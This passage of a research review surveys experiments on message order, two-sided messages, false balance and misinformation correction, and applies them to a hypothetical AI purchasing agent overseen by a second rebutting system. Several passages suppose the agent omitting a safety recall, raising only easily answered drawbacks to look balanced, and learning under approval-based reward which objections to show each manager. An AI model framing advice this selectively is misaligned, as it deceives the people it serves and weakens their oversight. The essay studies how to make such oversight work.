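Of the older courtroom experiments that Engel and colleagues review, some found primacy and others recency. Kerstholt and Jackson (1998) found recency whenever people gave a judgment after every item. When people judged only at the end, recency appeared only if they had received background information. The belief-adjustment model predicts part of this pattern. Insko's experiment (1962) is closer to the supplier case. When jurors did not already know that there was a dispute, order mattered only if the first statement ignored the evidence against it and the second discussed the evidence on both sides. In that case, the second statement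 had the advantage. The same arrangement arises when a purchasing agent leaves out the recall and a second system then weighs the recall against the low price.

### What people read in between

Political scientists have tested longer gaps using frames, which are messages that stress one consideration, such as cost or fairness. Chong and Druckman (2010) gave people one side's frame on either the Patriot Act, a US surveillance law, or limits to urban sprawl, and gave many of them the opposing frame at a later session. Most people ended up closer to the later frame, though the effect was weaker for the Patriot Act. People who had formed strong opinions after the first frame mostly kept them.

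In those experiments, participants received little or no relevant information between the two frames. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) changed that in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*. They ran four weekly sessions with 547 students and local residents, shortly after the US health care reform of 2010. In week 1, some people read two articles that supported universal government insurance by stressing inequality, while others read two that opposed it by stressing costs. In week 4, both groups read two articles from the other side. In an earlier test, people had found the two frames about equally effective.

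In weeks 2 and 3, some participants read only about unrelated topics, such as college football. Others read four more articles each week with the same frame as in week 1. The rest had 15 minutes each week to read whatever they liked, or nothing, from a page of 35 articles. The table gives average support for government insurance in weeks 1 and 4, on a 7-point scale.

| Weeks 2 and 3 | Inequality first, costs last | Costs first, inequality last | Residual influence |
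|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on health care | 5.43 → 4.47 | 3.75 → 5.35 | −0.9 and −0.3 |
| More articles with the first frame | 5.63 → 5.40 | 3.50 → 3.82 | 0.6 and 0.8 |
| Free choice of articles | 5.56 → 5.19 | 3.74 → 3.95 | 0.4 and 0.9 |

The last column compares each group with a baseline group that never read about health care and averaged 4.90 in week 1 and 4.95 in week 4. People who read one article from each side in week 1, and nothing more on the subject after that, scored almost the same (4.88 and 4.98). Because the baseline and the both-sides benchmark are so close, residual influence is easier to interpret here than in the supplier case.

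When nothing relevant came between the two messages, the two groups ended 0.9 points apart in favour of the last frame. With repetition, they ended 1.6 points apart in favour of the first frame, and with free choice, 1.2 points. So primacy was larger than recency in this experiment, and it appeared when something kept the first message in people's minds until the reply arrived. Recency appeared when people had three weeks to forget the first message and gave their opinion soon after the second. Neither effect appeared when people read both sides together.

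The free-choice result is the more worrying one for oversight, because these participants returned to the first frame without being pushed. Each week they could choose from four articles with each frame, and on average they chose about one more with the frame they already knew than with the opposing one. They became more certain of their opinions, and in week 4 they rated the opposing articles as less effective than the control group rated its own week 4 articles. People who had read both frames in week 1 also became more certain if they chose their own reading, but they divided that reading evenly between the two sides.

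The size of the effect is uncertain because the free-choice groups had only about 45 people each. Among those who started with the inequality frame, the final score of 5.19 was not significantly above the control group's 4.95, so the evidence for primacy is clearer in the group that started with costs. Health care was also a prominent and divisive topic, and Druckman and colleagues expected weaker results on issues that people care less about.

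The purchasing manager would be in a similar position if she spent two weeks reading the new supplier's brochures before the second system replied, or if the agent mentioned the savings again in every weekly report. A rebuttal that arrives with the recommendation, or soon after, avoids this and may also lead her to look into both sides.

### When the rebuttal is weak

In most of these experiments the second side had a reasonable case, but a real rebuttal may not have one. A weak rebuttal can backfire, especially after a strong first case. McKenzie and colleagues argue that this happens because listeners expect an advocate to give a biased summary of the evidence, so a case has to be fairly strong before it moves them in the intended direction.

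Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, developed a similar explanation and tested it in a game. Contestants try to convince a judge that a set of sticks is long or short on average by choosing which stick to show. Participants first played the contestant, which showed how they expected a persuader to behave, and then played the judge. About 67% expected a contestant to show the strongest evidence available. When these participants saw weak evidence, they moved away from the conclusion it supported. The effect of evidence strength depended significantly on this expectation, which supports the idea that people infer something from what the speaker did not show.

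A poor rebuttal can therefore be worse than none. Suppose the second system misses the recall because it cannot open the folder containing the notice, and replies only that the warranty is vaguely worded. The manager may conclude that there was nothing serious to find. She cannot tell from the reply alone whether the system searched thoroughly. She would need to know which files it read.

Changing how the second system is presented may also help, since weak cases did not backfire when they were clearly unbiased. The manager might therefore give a minor objection the weight it deserves if she sees the second system as a neutral reviewer that lists everything it finds, but the objection might backfire if she sees the system as an opponent making its best case.

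Adding weak points to a rebuttal does not reliably strengthen it. *The paradox of argument strength* describes an experiment on attitudes to a railway project. People who read one strong argument for the project had an average attitude of 3.75, while those who also read three weak arguments for it averaged 3.47, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. People seemed to average the arguments instead of adding them up. An earlier experiment in the same work, on another topic, found the opposite pattern. If the second system has found the recall, listing six trivial complaints beside it could therefore strengthen or weaken the rebuttal.

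### Detecting the flaw or trusting everyone less

The US Supreme Court held in *Daubert*, its decision on scientific evidence, that opposing expert testimony is an effective safeguard against junk science, as Levett notes in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*. But Levett says earlier research had shown that jurors may be unable to judge whether the science is valid, even when the opposing expert addresses the first expert's methods.

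In one mock-jury experiment, psychologists gave jurors a written trial transcript in which a defence expert relied on research of varying quality. Some jurors read no reply. Others read testimony from a prosecution expert, who either gave a standard reply or addressed the defence expert's methods. The replies made jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony instead of helping them tell sound research from flawed research. Jurors convicted more often when there was an opposing expert, whether or not the defence expert's research was valid and whether or not the reply discussed its methods.

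The rebuttal reduced the defence expert's influence, but the jurors showed no discernment, so a study that measured only residual influence might have counted it as a success. How much harm this does depends on how often the first speaker is wrong. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of every 100 recommendations from purchasing agents are misleading, and that a rebuttal makes managers 20 percentage points more likely to reject any recommendation, good or bad. They would then reject 2 more bad recommendations and 18 more good ones. If half of the recommendations were misleading, they would reject 10 more of each, which could be worthwhile if a bad contract costs much more than a missed opportunity.

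Rebuttal worked better in another mock-jury experiment. In a sexual assault case, 155 mock jurors read invalid forensic testimony about a hair comparison, followed by a response from either a defence expert or the judge. The defence expert taught jurors about the limits of the forensic evidence and increased the number of not-guilty verdicts, while the judge's instructions had no effect. This suggests that a specific reply from an opponent works better than a general caution from an authority. But because the testimony was invalid, general distrust of it would have led to more not-guilty verdicts, just as understanding its limits would. Only an experiment that also includes sound testimony can distinguish the two explanations.

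A manager may find it easier to judge the recall than jurors found it to judge a flaw in a research design, because she can read the recall notice herself. Jurors who hear two experts disagree about methods often have little to go on except which one sounds more convincing. A rebuttal that gives the manager a document she can check should therefore be more likely to improve her judgment than one that only disputes the agent's reasoning.

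## Experiments comparing one-sided and two-sided messages

In most of the experiments so far, a second speaker supplied the missing side. The purchasing agent could also supply it by mentioning the recall and explaining why it should not count against the supplier. Researchers have compared one-sided and two-sided messages from a single speaker since the Second World War. They mainly wanted to know which form persuades an audience more, and rarely checked which leaves it better informed. The more persuasive form may not be the more informative one, because a speaker who admits a small weakness and omits a large one may persuade very well.

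### The wartime broadcasts

In early 1945, the US Army worried that its soldiers expected Japan to collapse soon after Germany. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield, psychologists working for the army, played soldiers one of two radio talks arguing that the Pacific war would last at least two more years. One talk gave only reasons to expect a long war, while the other also mentioned reasons to expect a short one. The talks were otherwise identical, according to a summary from the SSRC, a US research council for the social sciences.

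The results, published in 1949, showed that the two talks were about equally persuasive overall, but their effects depended on what listeners already believed. Among men who already expected a long war, the net shift towards the talk's position was 52 percentage points after the one-sided version and 23 after the two-sided one. Among men who had expected a short war, it was 36 points after the one-sided version and 48 after the two-sided one. This suggested a simple rule of using one-sided messages for people who already agree and two-sided messages for sceptics.

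Soldiers who heard the two-sided talk were no more likely than those who heard the one-sided talk to think it had covered all the important facts. Hovland and his colleagues thought this was because neither talk mentioned that the Soviet Union might join the war against Japan, an omission that was more noticeable in a talk that seemed to weigh everything. But the soldiers could notice it only because they already knew the Soviet Union might join. The hospital manager has never heard of the recall, so she would not notice that a seemingly balanced message had left it out.

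### What the pooled studies show

Later researchers found that the effect of a two-sided message depends on whether the speaker answers the opposing arguments. Allen (1991), in *Meta‐analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one‐sided and two‐sided messages*, pooled the existing studies. Refutational two-sided messages, which answer the opposing arguments, persuaded people most, one-sided messages came second, and non-refutational two-sided messages came last. Allen also tested a version of the wartime rule, derived from the elaboration likelihood model, in which the better form depends on whether the audience already agrees. The pooled results did not support this rule and better fitted the discounting hypothesis that audiences give less weight to a speaker who seems to be hiding the other side.

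In a single pair of messages, one can be more persuasive for reasons unrelated to sidedness, such as an unusually good sentence. Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, therefore compared the three forms across 17 messages. They found the same ranking, and the effects were consistent across messages.

The largest analysis is O'Keefe's from 1999, which covered 107 comparisons and 20,111 participants. O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, reports the results as correlations (*r*), which are positive when the two-sided message persuades more. For groups of equal size, a correlation converts to a standardised effect as follows:

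$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}$$

| Two-sided message, compared with a one-sided one | Studies | *r* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutational | 42 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Non-refutational | 65 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

These differences are small. If managers' ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the supplier case, the agent would gain about 3 points on the 100-point scale by answering an objection and lose about 2 by mentioning it without answering it. O'Keefe attributes the loss to the unanswered objection, which gives the audience a reason to disagree.

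In the 1999 analysis, non-refutational messages were less persuasive than one-sided messages on social and political topics, but about as persuasive in consumer advertising. One likely reason is that people expect advertisements to hide drawbacks, so admitting one earns enough trust to offset the damage. Eisend's review of advertising research (2006) was more favourable to two-sided advertisements, finding that they improved credibility, attitudes to the brand and intentions to buy. A purchasing agent falls between an advertiser and an adviser. A frank admission may impress the manager if she thinks of the agent as a salesperson, but if she thinks of it as a neutral assistant, she probably expects it to mention drawbacks anyway.

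O’Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don’t Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, put these results in perspective. They reanalysed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story or use humour. The typical average difference was *r* = 0.10, and sidedness had the smallest of all, at −0.002. That near-zero figure comes partly from mixing two kinds of message that pull in opposite directions. Weighting O'Keefe's two correlations by their numbers of studies gives almost exactly zero:

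$$\frac{42(0.08) + 65(-0.05)}{107} \approx 0.001$$

But results also varied widely between studies. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a prediction interval, the range that should contain the true effect in 95% of similar future studies. For sidedness it ran from −0.277 to 0.273, or about −0.58 to 0.57 as standardised effects. In the supplier case, the effect could be anything from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 11. Across the 30 choices, separating the studies by type of message or audience did little to narrow such intervals. This variation is hard to reconcile with the consistency that Allen and colleagues found across 17 messages, although one research team tested all of those messages with one procedure, while the 107 comparisons came from many teams and procedures.

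One-sided and two-sided messages can both have large effects even when the difference between them is small. If a one-sided recommendation raises the manager's rating by 12 points and a two-sided one raises it by 13, the choice of form hardly matters, but both raise her rating substantially.

### Homeopathy supporters who read both sides

In *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026), Liekefett and Becker ran experiments testing two-sided messages on people who already disagreed with the conclusion. They recruited 1,124 people who believed that homeopathy works better than a placebo. Most read two short texts. One described individual studies that favoured homeopathy, and the other explained the scientific consensus that the evidence as a whole shows no benefit beyond placebo.

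In the first two experiments, participants rated how trustworthy they found research on homeopathy after each text. More of them gave up their belief in homeopathy when the favourable studies came first. In the first experiment (286 people), the share who said by the end that homeopathy does not work was 35 percentage points higher than in a control group when the favourable studies came first, and 19 points higher when the consensus came first. In the second (322 people), putting the favourable studies first raised that share by 18 points, while putting the consensus first had no reliable effect on it.

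The third experiment, with 516 people, showed that this apparent recency effect depended on the question between the texts. When people rated their trust in the research between the texts, putting the favourable studies first raised the share of disbelievers by 18 points compared with the reverse order. Without that rating, the difference was 3 points in the other direction and not statistically significant. Liekefett and Becker explain this by people's efforts to be consistent. Supporters who have just called the research trustworthy find it harder to dismiss when its findings go against their views. They acknowledge that the belief-adjustment model also fits the results.

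Engel and colleagues asked for a provisional verdict midway and detected no effect of this kind, perhaps because a provisional verdict commits a juror to one side, while a trust rating commits the reader to a source that will soon supply evidence for the other side. A hospital might get a similar benefit by asking the manager how much she trusts the purchasing files before the second system quotes the recall notice from them, though nobody has tested this on a decision like hers.

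The third experiment also included a group that read only the consensus. The wartime rule predicts that people who disagree will respond better to both sides, but the consensus-only text produced the most changes of belief, and three of the four two-sided versions did significantly worse. The exception put the favourable studies first and included the trust rating. The two-sided versions set the favourable studies against the wider evidence without answering them directly, so their weaker results are roughly what the pooled studies predict for non-refutational messages.

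The consensus-only text left out real studies and still led more people to the correct answer. Omitting evidence can therefore improve accuracy when that evidence is misleading. But readers can't tell from the message whether the missing evidence was misleading, which makes oversight difficult. An agent could send the same four paragraphs whether it had omitted one unrepresentative complaint or a recall.

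### Mentioning objections to win trust

Suppose the purchasing agent adds a sentence to its message: "The casing scratches easily, but the supplier replaces damaged units free of charge." The message is now two-sided and refutational. The agent also seems to have looked for problems, but the manager still doesn't know about the recall or the exit penalty.

The experiments partly support the worry about such a message. On average, a speaker who mentions objections and answers them is somewhat more persuasive than one who ignores them, and the advertising research also found gains in credibility. Early work by Hovland and his colleagues suggested that two-sided messages help most when the audience doubts the speaker's honesty, as a manager wary of AI would. But the average gain is only 0.16 standard deviations and varies widely, so we can't assume that an apparently balanced agent will be more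 persuasive than an openly partisan one in a given case.

Those averages apply to a persuader who picks a form in advance without knowing whether it suits the audience. An AI agent that handles thousands of recommendations could do better. If its developers reward it when managers approve its proposals, training could teach it which objections to raise with which managers, even if nobody intends this. Its gains might then be closer to the top of the range that O'Keefe and Hoeken report than to the average. This is speculation, since the studies in their review concern fixed messages.

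A balanced tone doesn't show that an agent is honest, because a selective agent can use the same format. The manager can, however, check whether the agent has raised the most important objections. She might ask it for the strongest reason to reject the supplier and compare its answer with the second system's. If the agent mentions scratched casings and the second system mentions a dosing fault, she learns that the pumps may have a more serious problem and that the agent didn't raise it when asked.

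The second system could use the same technique honestly by first agreeing that the new pumps are cheaper and that the nurses prefer them, then explaining why the recall matters more. Its rebuttal would then be a refutational two-sided message. *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes* (Xu and Petty, 2024) reports three studies with 963 people, which found that two-sided messages can make people with strong attitudes more open to the opposing position. Openness is a weaker result than a change of mind, and Liekefett and Becker point out that some of the questions used to measure it may only capture whether people liked the message. *Study suggests persuasive messaging can help counter vaccine misinformation by mitigating anger* (Ellwood, 2021) describes research in which refutational two-sided messages improved attitudes to vaccines, apparently because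 they made people less angry. A manager who has already praised the new supplier to her colleagues may take a rebuttal better if it first concedes what she got right.

### Resistance to a later rebuttal

A two-sided message may have a larger effect than a one-sided message once the audience has heard the other side's reply. Lumsdaine and Janis (1953) played high-school students a recorded talk arguing that the Soviet Union would not be able to produce atomic bombs in large numbers for at least five years. Some students heard a one-sided version, and others heard a version that also discussed opposing arguments. A week later, part of each group heard a different speaker argue the opposite. The table gives the net percentage of students who had moved towards the first talk's position by the end, with residual influence calculated from a baseline of no change.

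| First talk | No reply | After the reply | Residual influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 64% | 2% | 0.03 |
| Two-sided | 69% | 61% | 0.88 |

The two versions worked about equally well when no reply followed, but a reply wiped out almost all of the one-sided talk's effect and hardly changed that of the two-sided talk. The loss of the one-sided effect agrees with the recovery that Gehlbach and colleagues found in the school-merger experiment, though the two-sided result suggests that such a recovery depends on the first speaker having ignored the opposing arguments.

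That would make rebuttal a weaker safeguard. A hospital might tell its purchasing agent to discuss drawbacks, reasonably believing that this makes the advice fairer. But if the agent picks drawbacks it can easily answer, or gives a plausible but poor answer to a serious one, the manager could be harder to correct than if the agent had only argued for the supplier. By the time the second system mentions the recall, she may have already read that the supplier "resolved a minor quality issue last year" and consider the matter settled.

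But this is one experiment from the early 1950s, with school students and a single topic, and the gap between its two rows is far larger than almost any other in research on sidedness. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, even if its direction is right. The direction has more support, because the result helped start the research on inoculation. The study also does not show that the students who held firm were wrong to do so. Lumsdaine and Janis measured only whether opinions held, and resisting a rebuttal is useful when the first message was accurate and the rebuttal is misleading.

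The second system would do best to address the agent's answers as well as its claims. If the agent has written that the supplier resolved the quality issue, repeating that there was a recall adds little, but showing that the replacement part has not passed its safety test would give the manager a reason to reopen the question. To do that, the second system has to read the agent's message before it replies, as well as searching the files independently.

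### When equal space misleads

Requiring equal space for both sides, an obvious way to prevent selective framing, can mislead people when the evidence is lopsided. Journalists call this problem false balance. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, summarises several studies by Dixon, Clarke and colleagues on the discredited link between vaccines and autism. Readers of articles that presented both views perceived more disagreement and less certainty among experts than readers of articles that gave only the dominant view. Studies on other topics had more mixed results, and in one of them, quoting a dissenting expert had no reliable effect.

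The readers of those articles had little else to go on, so Koehler tested whether people could correct for false balance if they had exact figures. He gave 393 people the results of a poll of leading economists. On a statement about taxing carbon, for example, 93% of the economists agreed and 2% disagreed. In half of the conditions, participants also read two short comments, one from an economist on each side, and knew how the comments had been chosen. On issues where economists mostly agreed, people who read the comments perceived less agreement than people who saw only the percentages, and were less inclined to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on issues that divided the economists.

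In three similar experiments, people estimated films' overall ratings from a count of positive, mixed and negative reviews. Adding the best and the worst review made them distinguish less sharply between good and mediocre films. The effects were *d* = 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59, and the largest came from the version that drew people's attention to each review by asking them to rate it. Koehler thinks false balance may therefore have more influence in ordinary reading, where quotations attract more attention than background statistics. One possible cause of the effect is that people made too little allowance for how the reviews were selected, as did the readers of one-sided legal cases in the study by Brenner and colleagues.

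A hospital that demands a rebuttal to every recommendation could create the same problem. Even if 90 of every 100 recommendations are sound, the manager will read one message for and one against each, and may start to see every purchase as a close call. A note that the second system checked 200 contract terms and objected to only one would probably help, but the comments swayed Koehler's participants even though they had precise numbers. The second system should also be free to report that it found no serious objection.

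False balance also affects the both-sides benchmark. Giving the comparison group three arguments for each side sets a sensible standard if the evidence is roughly even, as it was in the school-merger experiment. If the evidence strongly favours one side, an equal number of arguments will mislead the comparison group too, and a rebuttal that moves people towards that group's average judgment will look more successful than it is. The comparison group then needs all the relevant facts in proportion to their importance, even if that means five paragraphs for one side and one sentence for the other.

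## Experiments on correcting a claim after people have absorbed it

Most speakers in the experiments on order and sidedness gave reasons that were true or at least arguable, so it was hard to say how much those reasons should have influenced people's final views. Psychologists have also studied a simpler case, in which a message contains a false claim and a later message withdraws it. People should give a false claim no weight, so any influence it still has after the withdrawal is a mistake.

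### The warehouse fire

The standard experiment uses a fictional warehouse fire. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, gave 61 students a booklet of 13 short reports on the investigation, adapted from an earlier experiment by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow. There had been a short circuit near a closet, and according to the fifth report the closet held oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. One group read in the eleventh report that the closet had held no paint or gas cylinders. A second group received no correction. A third group read that the closet was empty and that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders, so they read about the same items without any link to the fire.

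The students wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on another task and then filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions asked about facts in the reports, and ten required an inference, such as what could have caused the explosions or the toxic fumes. Johnson and Seifert counted the inferences that fitted a story of carelessly stored paint and gas. The average was 3.88 in the uncorrected group, 3.40 in the corrected group and 1.13 in the group that read about the shop. With the shop group as the baseline, residual influence is:

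$$\frac{3.40 - 1.13}{3.88 - 1.13} \approx 0.83$$

The correction removed less than a fifth of the claim's effect, and the corrected and uncorrected groups did not differ statistically significantly. Most students in the corrected group had noticed the correction, since 80% recalled it. Remembering the paint and gas doesn't explain the result either, because 80% of the shop group remembered what the shop sold, but the group rarely used it in their answers.

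A direct question would have missed most of the corrected claim's lingering influence. When Johnson and Seifert asked what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of the whole sample named the paint and gas, even though one of the three groups had no reason to doubt that the closet contained them. Students used the claim when they had to explain something else. Suppose the purchasing agent had wrongly written that the new supplier delivers in three days, and the second system corrected this to ten. The hospital manager might give the right figure if asked and still order too few spare pumps.

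In a second experiment with 81 students, Johnson and Seifert tested whether a replacement explanation helps. Some students read only that the closet had been empty. Others also read that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances, suggesting arson. A comparison group read about the rags but never about paint or gas in the closet. The table gives the average number of answers of each kind.

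| What students read | Inferences from paint and gas | Inferences from arson | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Claim, bare correction | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Claim, correction and arson evidence | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Arson evidence only | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The bare correction again had almost no effect. With the arson evidence, residual influence on inferences fell to about 0.23 ((2.60 − 2.10)/(4.32 − 2.10)). This fits the mental-model theory, which holds that people keep a discredited cause until they have another one.

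In the last column, however, students who had the arson explanation still mentioned the paint and gas about as often as students who had never received a correction. Johnson and Seifert conclude that an alternative explanation does not necessarily prevent all influence of the original claim. But this count includes the free-recall test, which asked students to write down what they had read, so some of the mentions may reflect memory rather than belief.

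Later researchers based advice on this result. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* distinguishes a retraction, which only withdraws a claim, from a refutation, which explains why it was wrong, and reports that refutations work better. It also cites a recommendation that the new explanation should cover as much as the old one and be about as complex. A second system that corrects the delivery time should therefore also explain where the three-day figure came from, for example that it applies only to spare parts.

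### How much of a false claim survives on average

The warehouse experiments were small, with about 20 students in each group. Several teams have pooled larger sets of studies, and their figures look wildly different, partly because they measure different things. Chan, Albarracín and colleagues published one of the best-known analyses in 2017. *Debunking* covers 52 samples and 6,878 people, and reports three effects:

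| Effect | Groups compared | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Claim only, against neither message | 2.41 to 3.08 |
| Debunking | Claim and correction, against claim only | 1.14 to 1.33 |
| Persistence | Claim and correction, against neither message | 0.75 to 1.06 |

These effects are very large for persuasion research, where the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided message makes a difference of perhaps 0.1 or 0.2. A likely reason is that many of the claims concerned invented events. People have no prior belief about whether a closet they have never heard of contained paint and gas, so a single sentence gives them a fairly firm one.

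Dividing persistence by the misinformation effect gives a residual influence of about a third (0.75/2.41 and 1.06/3.08). But we can also start from the debunking effect and calculate what it should have left behind, which gives more than half:

$$\frac{2.41 - 1.14}{2.41} \approx 0.53, \qquad \frac{3.08 - 1.33}{3.08} \approx 0.57$$

The two methods would agree if all three figures came from the same people on one scale. They probably disagree because each *d* depends on how much answers vary within the groups compared, and because not every experiment includes all three groups. So the 2017 figures support only a rough estimate of the residual influence, between a third and a little over a half.

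Walter and Murphy's 2018 meta-analysis found an average correction effect of *r* = 0.35, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.75. The lower persistence figure from 2017 is the same size, but it measures how much of the misinformation's effect remained after correction, rather than how much the correction reduced it.

Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, looked only at the effect misinformation still had after a correction. Across 32 studies with 6,527 people, this effect was *r* = −0.05 (the negative sign means people still leaned towards the misinformation). That is a *d* of only about 0.10, and it barely reached statistical significance (*p* = .045). Chan and colleagues had found persistence seven to ten times as large.

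The size of the original effect could explain much of that gap. If a claim moves people by 3 standard deviations and a third of the effect survives correction, persistence is 1.0. If it moves them by 0.3 and a third survives, persistence is 0.1. Corrections could therefore have removed the same share of the effect in both sets of studies. The two teams may also have included different kinds of study, and a small average can combine some studies with a lot of persistence and others with none. For a hospital, the absolute error matters more than the share, since a manager whom a false claim barely moved has little left to correct.

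Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the misinformation. They worked less well when people had attributed the claim to a credible source, had met it several times or received the correction after a delay. A hospital could apply the finding about sources by sending the second system's objection back to the purchasing agent. If the agent then withdraws its claim about delivery times, the manager no longer has to decide which system to believe.

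In the 2017 analysis, false beliefs persisted more strongly when people had come up with their own reasons for them. A manager who has explained to colleagues in a meeting why three-day delivery will save money may therefore be harder to correct than one who has only read the figure. More detailed corrections were associated with larger debunking effects but also with more persistence of the false belief. One possible explanation is that researchers write longer corrections for claims that are harder to correct, but the analysis can't test that.

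### The dispute over science corrections

In 2023, Chan and Albarracín published a second meta-analysis, of corrections to false claims about science. After they fixed some coding errors, it covered 75 studies and 245 effect sizes. They concluded that "attempts to debunk science-relevant misinformation were, on average, not successful", with an average *d* of 0.11 that was not statistically different from zero. They had changed the meaning of "debunking effect" since the 2017 meta-analysis, so the two results aren't directly comparable, even though the later one looks far worse.

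The 2023 analysis combined correction effects (called "debunking" in the 2017 analysis) and persistence effects into one average, counting correction effects as positive and persistence effects as negative.

The manager's invented ratings show the consequence. She started at 50, rose to 62 and came back to 54, so the correction effect is 8 points and the persistence effect is 4. Averaging +8 and −4 gives 2. If she had come back only to 56, the two effects would have been +6 and −6 and the average would have been zero, even though the rebuttal had undone half of the framing. More generally, if a claim moves people by *M* and a share ρ of that movement survives, the average of the two effects is:

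$$\frac{M(1-\rho) - M\rho}{2} = \frac{M(1 - 2\rho)}{2}$$

This is zero when ρ is one half, so an average near zero means that corrections removed about half of the claim's influence, not that they had no effect.

Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, illustrated the same objection with a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Nobody would average the five pounds lost with the five pounds not lost and conclude that the diet had no effect. When he separated the results, he found an average of 0.48 for correction and −0.39 for persistence, both clearly different from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, also attributed the null result to "the inappropriate pooling of two distinct effect types".

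In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend the pooled figure as a measure of whether the correction overcame the misinformation. By "debunking" they mean disproving a misconception, not just weakening belief in it. They also pooled the effects because only 28% of the experiments reported both, and pooling let them use the rest. They say they never suggested that corrections had no effect, and they put the separate correction effect at 0.39, using a different statistical model from Simmons.

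Their third argument is about publication bias. The correction results seemed to be missing studies in which corrections failed, and the persistence results seemed to be missing studies in which little persisted. Researchers may be publishing whichever outcome they set out to study. The combined results looked more balanced, which Chan and Albarracin see as a reason to combine them. But two sets of results skewed in opposite directions can look balanced together while both are still skewed. The pattern is better read as a sign that both separate averages may be too large.

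The critics have the stronger argument about wording, because readers will usually take "not successful" to mean that nothing happened. Researchers disagree about how many readers did so. Butler and colleagues judged that 35% of 52 papers citing the 2023 analysis used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect, while Chan and Albarracin counted only six of the same 52, or about 12%.

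Simmons also warns readers not to cite any of these averages, including his own, because the studies differ so much that even the average of the correction effects alone has no clear meaning. The same problem affects the 2017 and 2020 meta-analyses. Someone who wants to know whether a rebuttal will work in a hospital would learn more from one experiment with a similar task than from an average over studies of vaccines, fictional fires and climate change.

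There is little disagreement that debunking generally reduces misperceptions without eliminating them. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement written for the American Psychological Association, reaches this conclusion and adds that debunking works best when it explains in detail why the claim is wrong. Swire-Thompson, one of the critics who wrote with Butler, was part of the group that wrote the statement.

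### What happened to the backfire effect

For some years, many people believed that correcting a claim could strengthen belief in it. The idea came from five experiments that Nyhan and Reifler ran in 2005 and 2006 and published in 2010. Students read mock news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim, for example about the war in Iraq, and some versions included a passage correcting it. In two of the five experiments, the correction increased belief in the claim among people already inclined to believe it. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect.

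In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan describes how journalists and other researchers turned the backfire finding into a general law, which the original results never supported. Other researchers then ran a large replication across many issues and found no backfire. Nyhan now considers such effects "extremely rare in practice" and accepts that corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

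Nyhan and Reifler thought that corrections backfired because people were defending a political belief against sound information. The weak rebuttals that McKenzie and colleagues studied can backfire because listeners infer from a weak case that the speaker had nothing better. The failure to replicate Nyhan and Reifler's effect is little evidence against this one, so a hospital still has reason to worry about a second system that objects only to the colour of the casing.

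Nyhan thinks political misperceptions last for more ordinary reasons, such as the effects of corrections fading and politicians repeating the claims. When Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, belief that he had been born in the United States rose at once, but by 2012 it had fallen back to its earlier level. Corrections also often don't reach the people who saw the claim. Before the 2016 US election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

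A mandatory rebuttal will reach the manager, because she can't sign without seeing it. If she decides the same day, its effect also has little time to fade. But she may reconsider when the contract comes up for review, and by then the effect could have faded while the agent's monthly reports continued. Noting the objection in the contract file would take little effort.

### A confession that people know is fake

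The students in the warehouse study had only a written retraction, and may have doubted it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether a claim still influences people who say they know it is fabricated. They made deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered videos of people appearing to do or say things they never did, and warned some viewers beforehand that the video was fake.

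In the first two experiments, with 175 and 275 people, a fictional local official seemed to admit on hidden camera that he had taken a bribe. A control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words. Viewers then rated whether he was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with zero labelled "impossible to say". The second experiment also included a real video with the same script, and a general warning that merely mentioned the existence of deepfakes. These are its results:

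| Warning before the video | Guilt rating, fake video | Guilt rating, real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General: deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific: this video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group averaged −0.29, so the residual influence after the specific warning was (0.62 + 0.29)/(2.14 + 0.29), or about 0.37. Disbelief in the warning explains little of this influence. Among the 47 people who received either warning and agreed that the video was fake, the average was still 0.43, and 45% said he was guilty and cited what he said in the video. In the first experiment, 54% of those who believed the specific warning did the same, compared with 12% of the control group. In a third experiment, with 223 people, a vegan influencer confessed to eating a burger, and half of those who believed the warning still relied on her confession.

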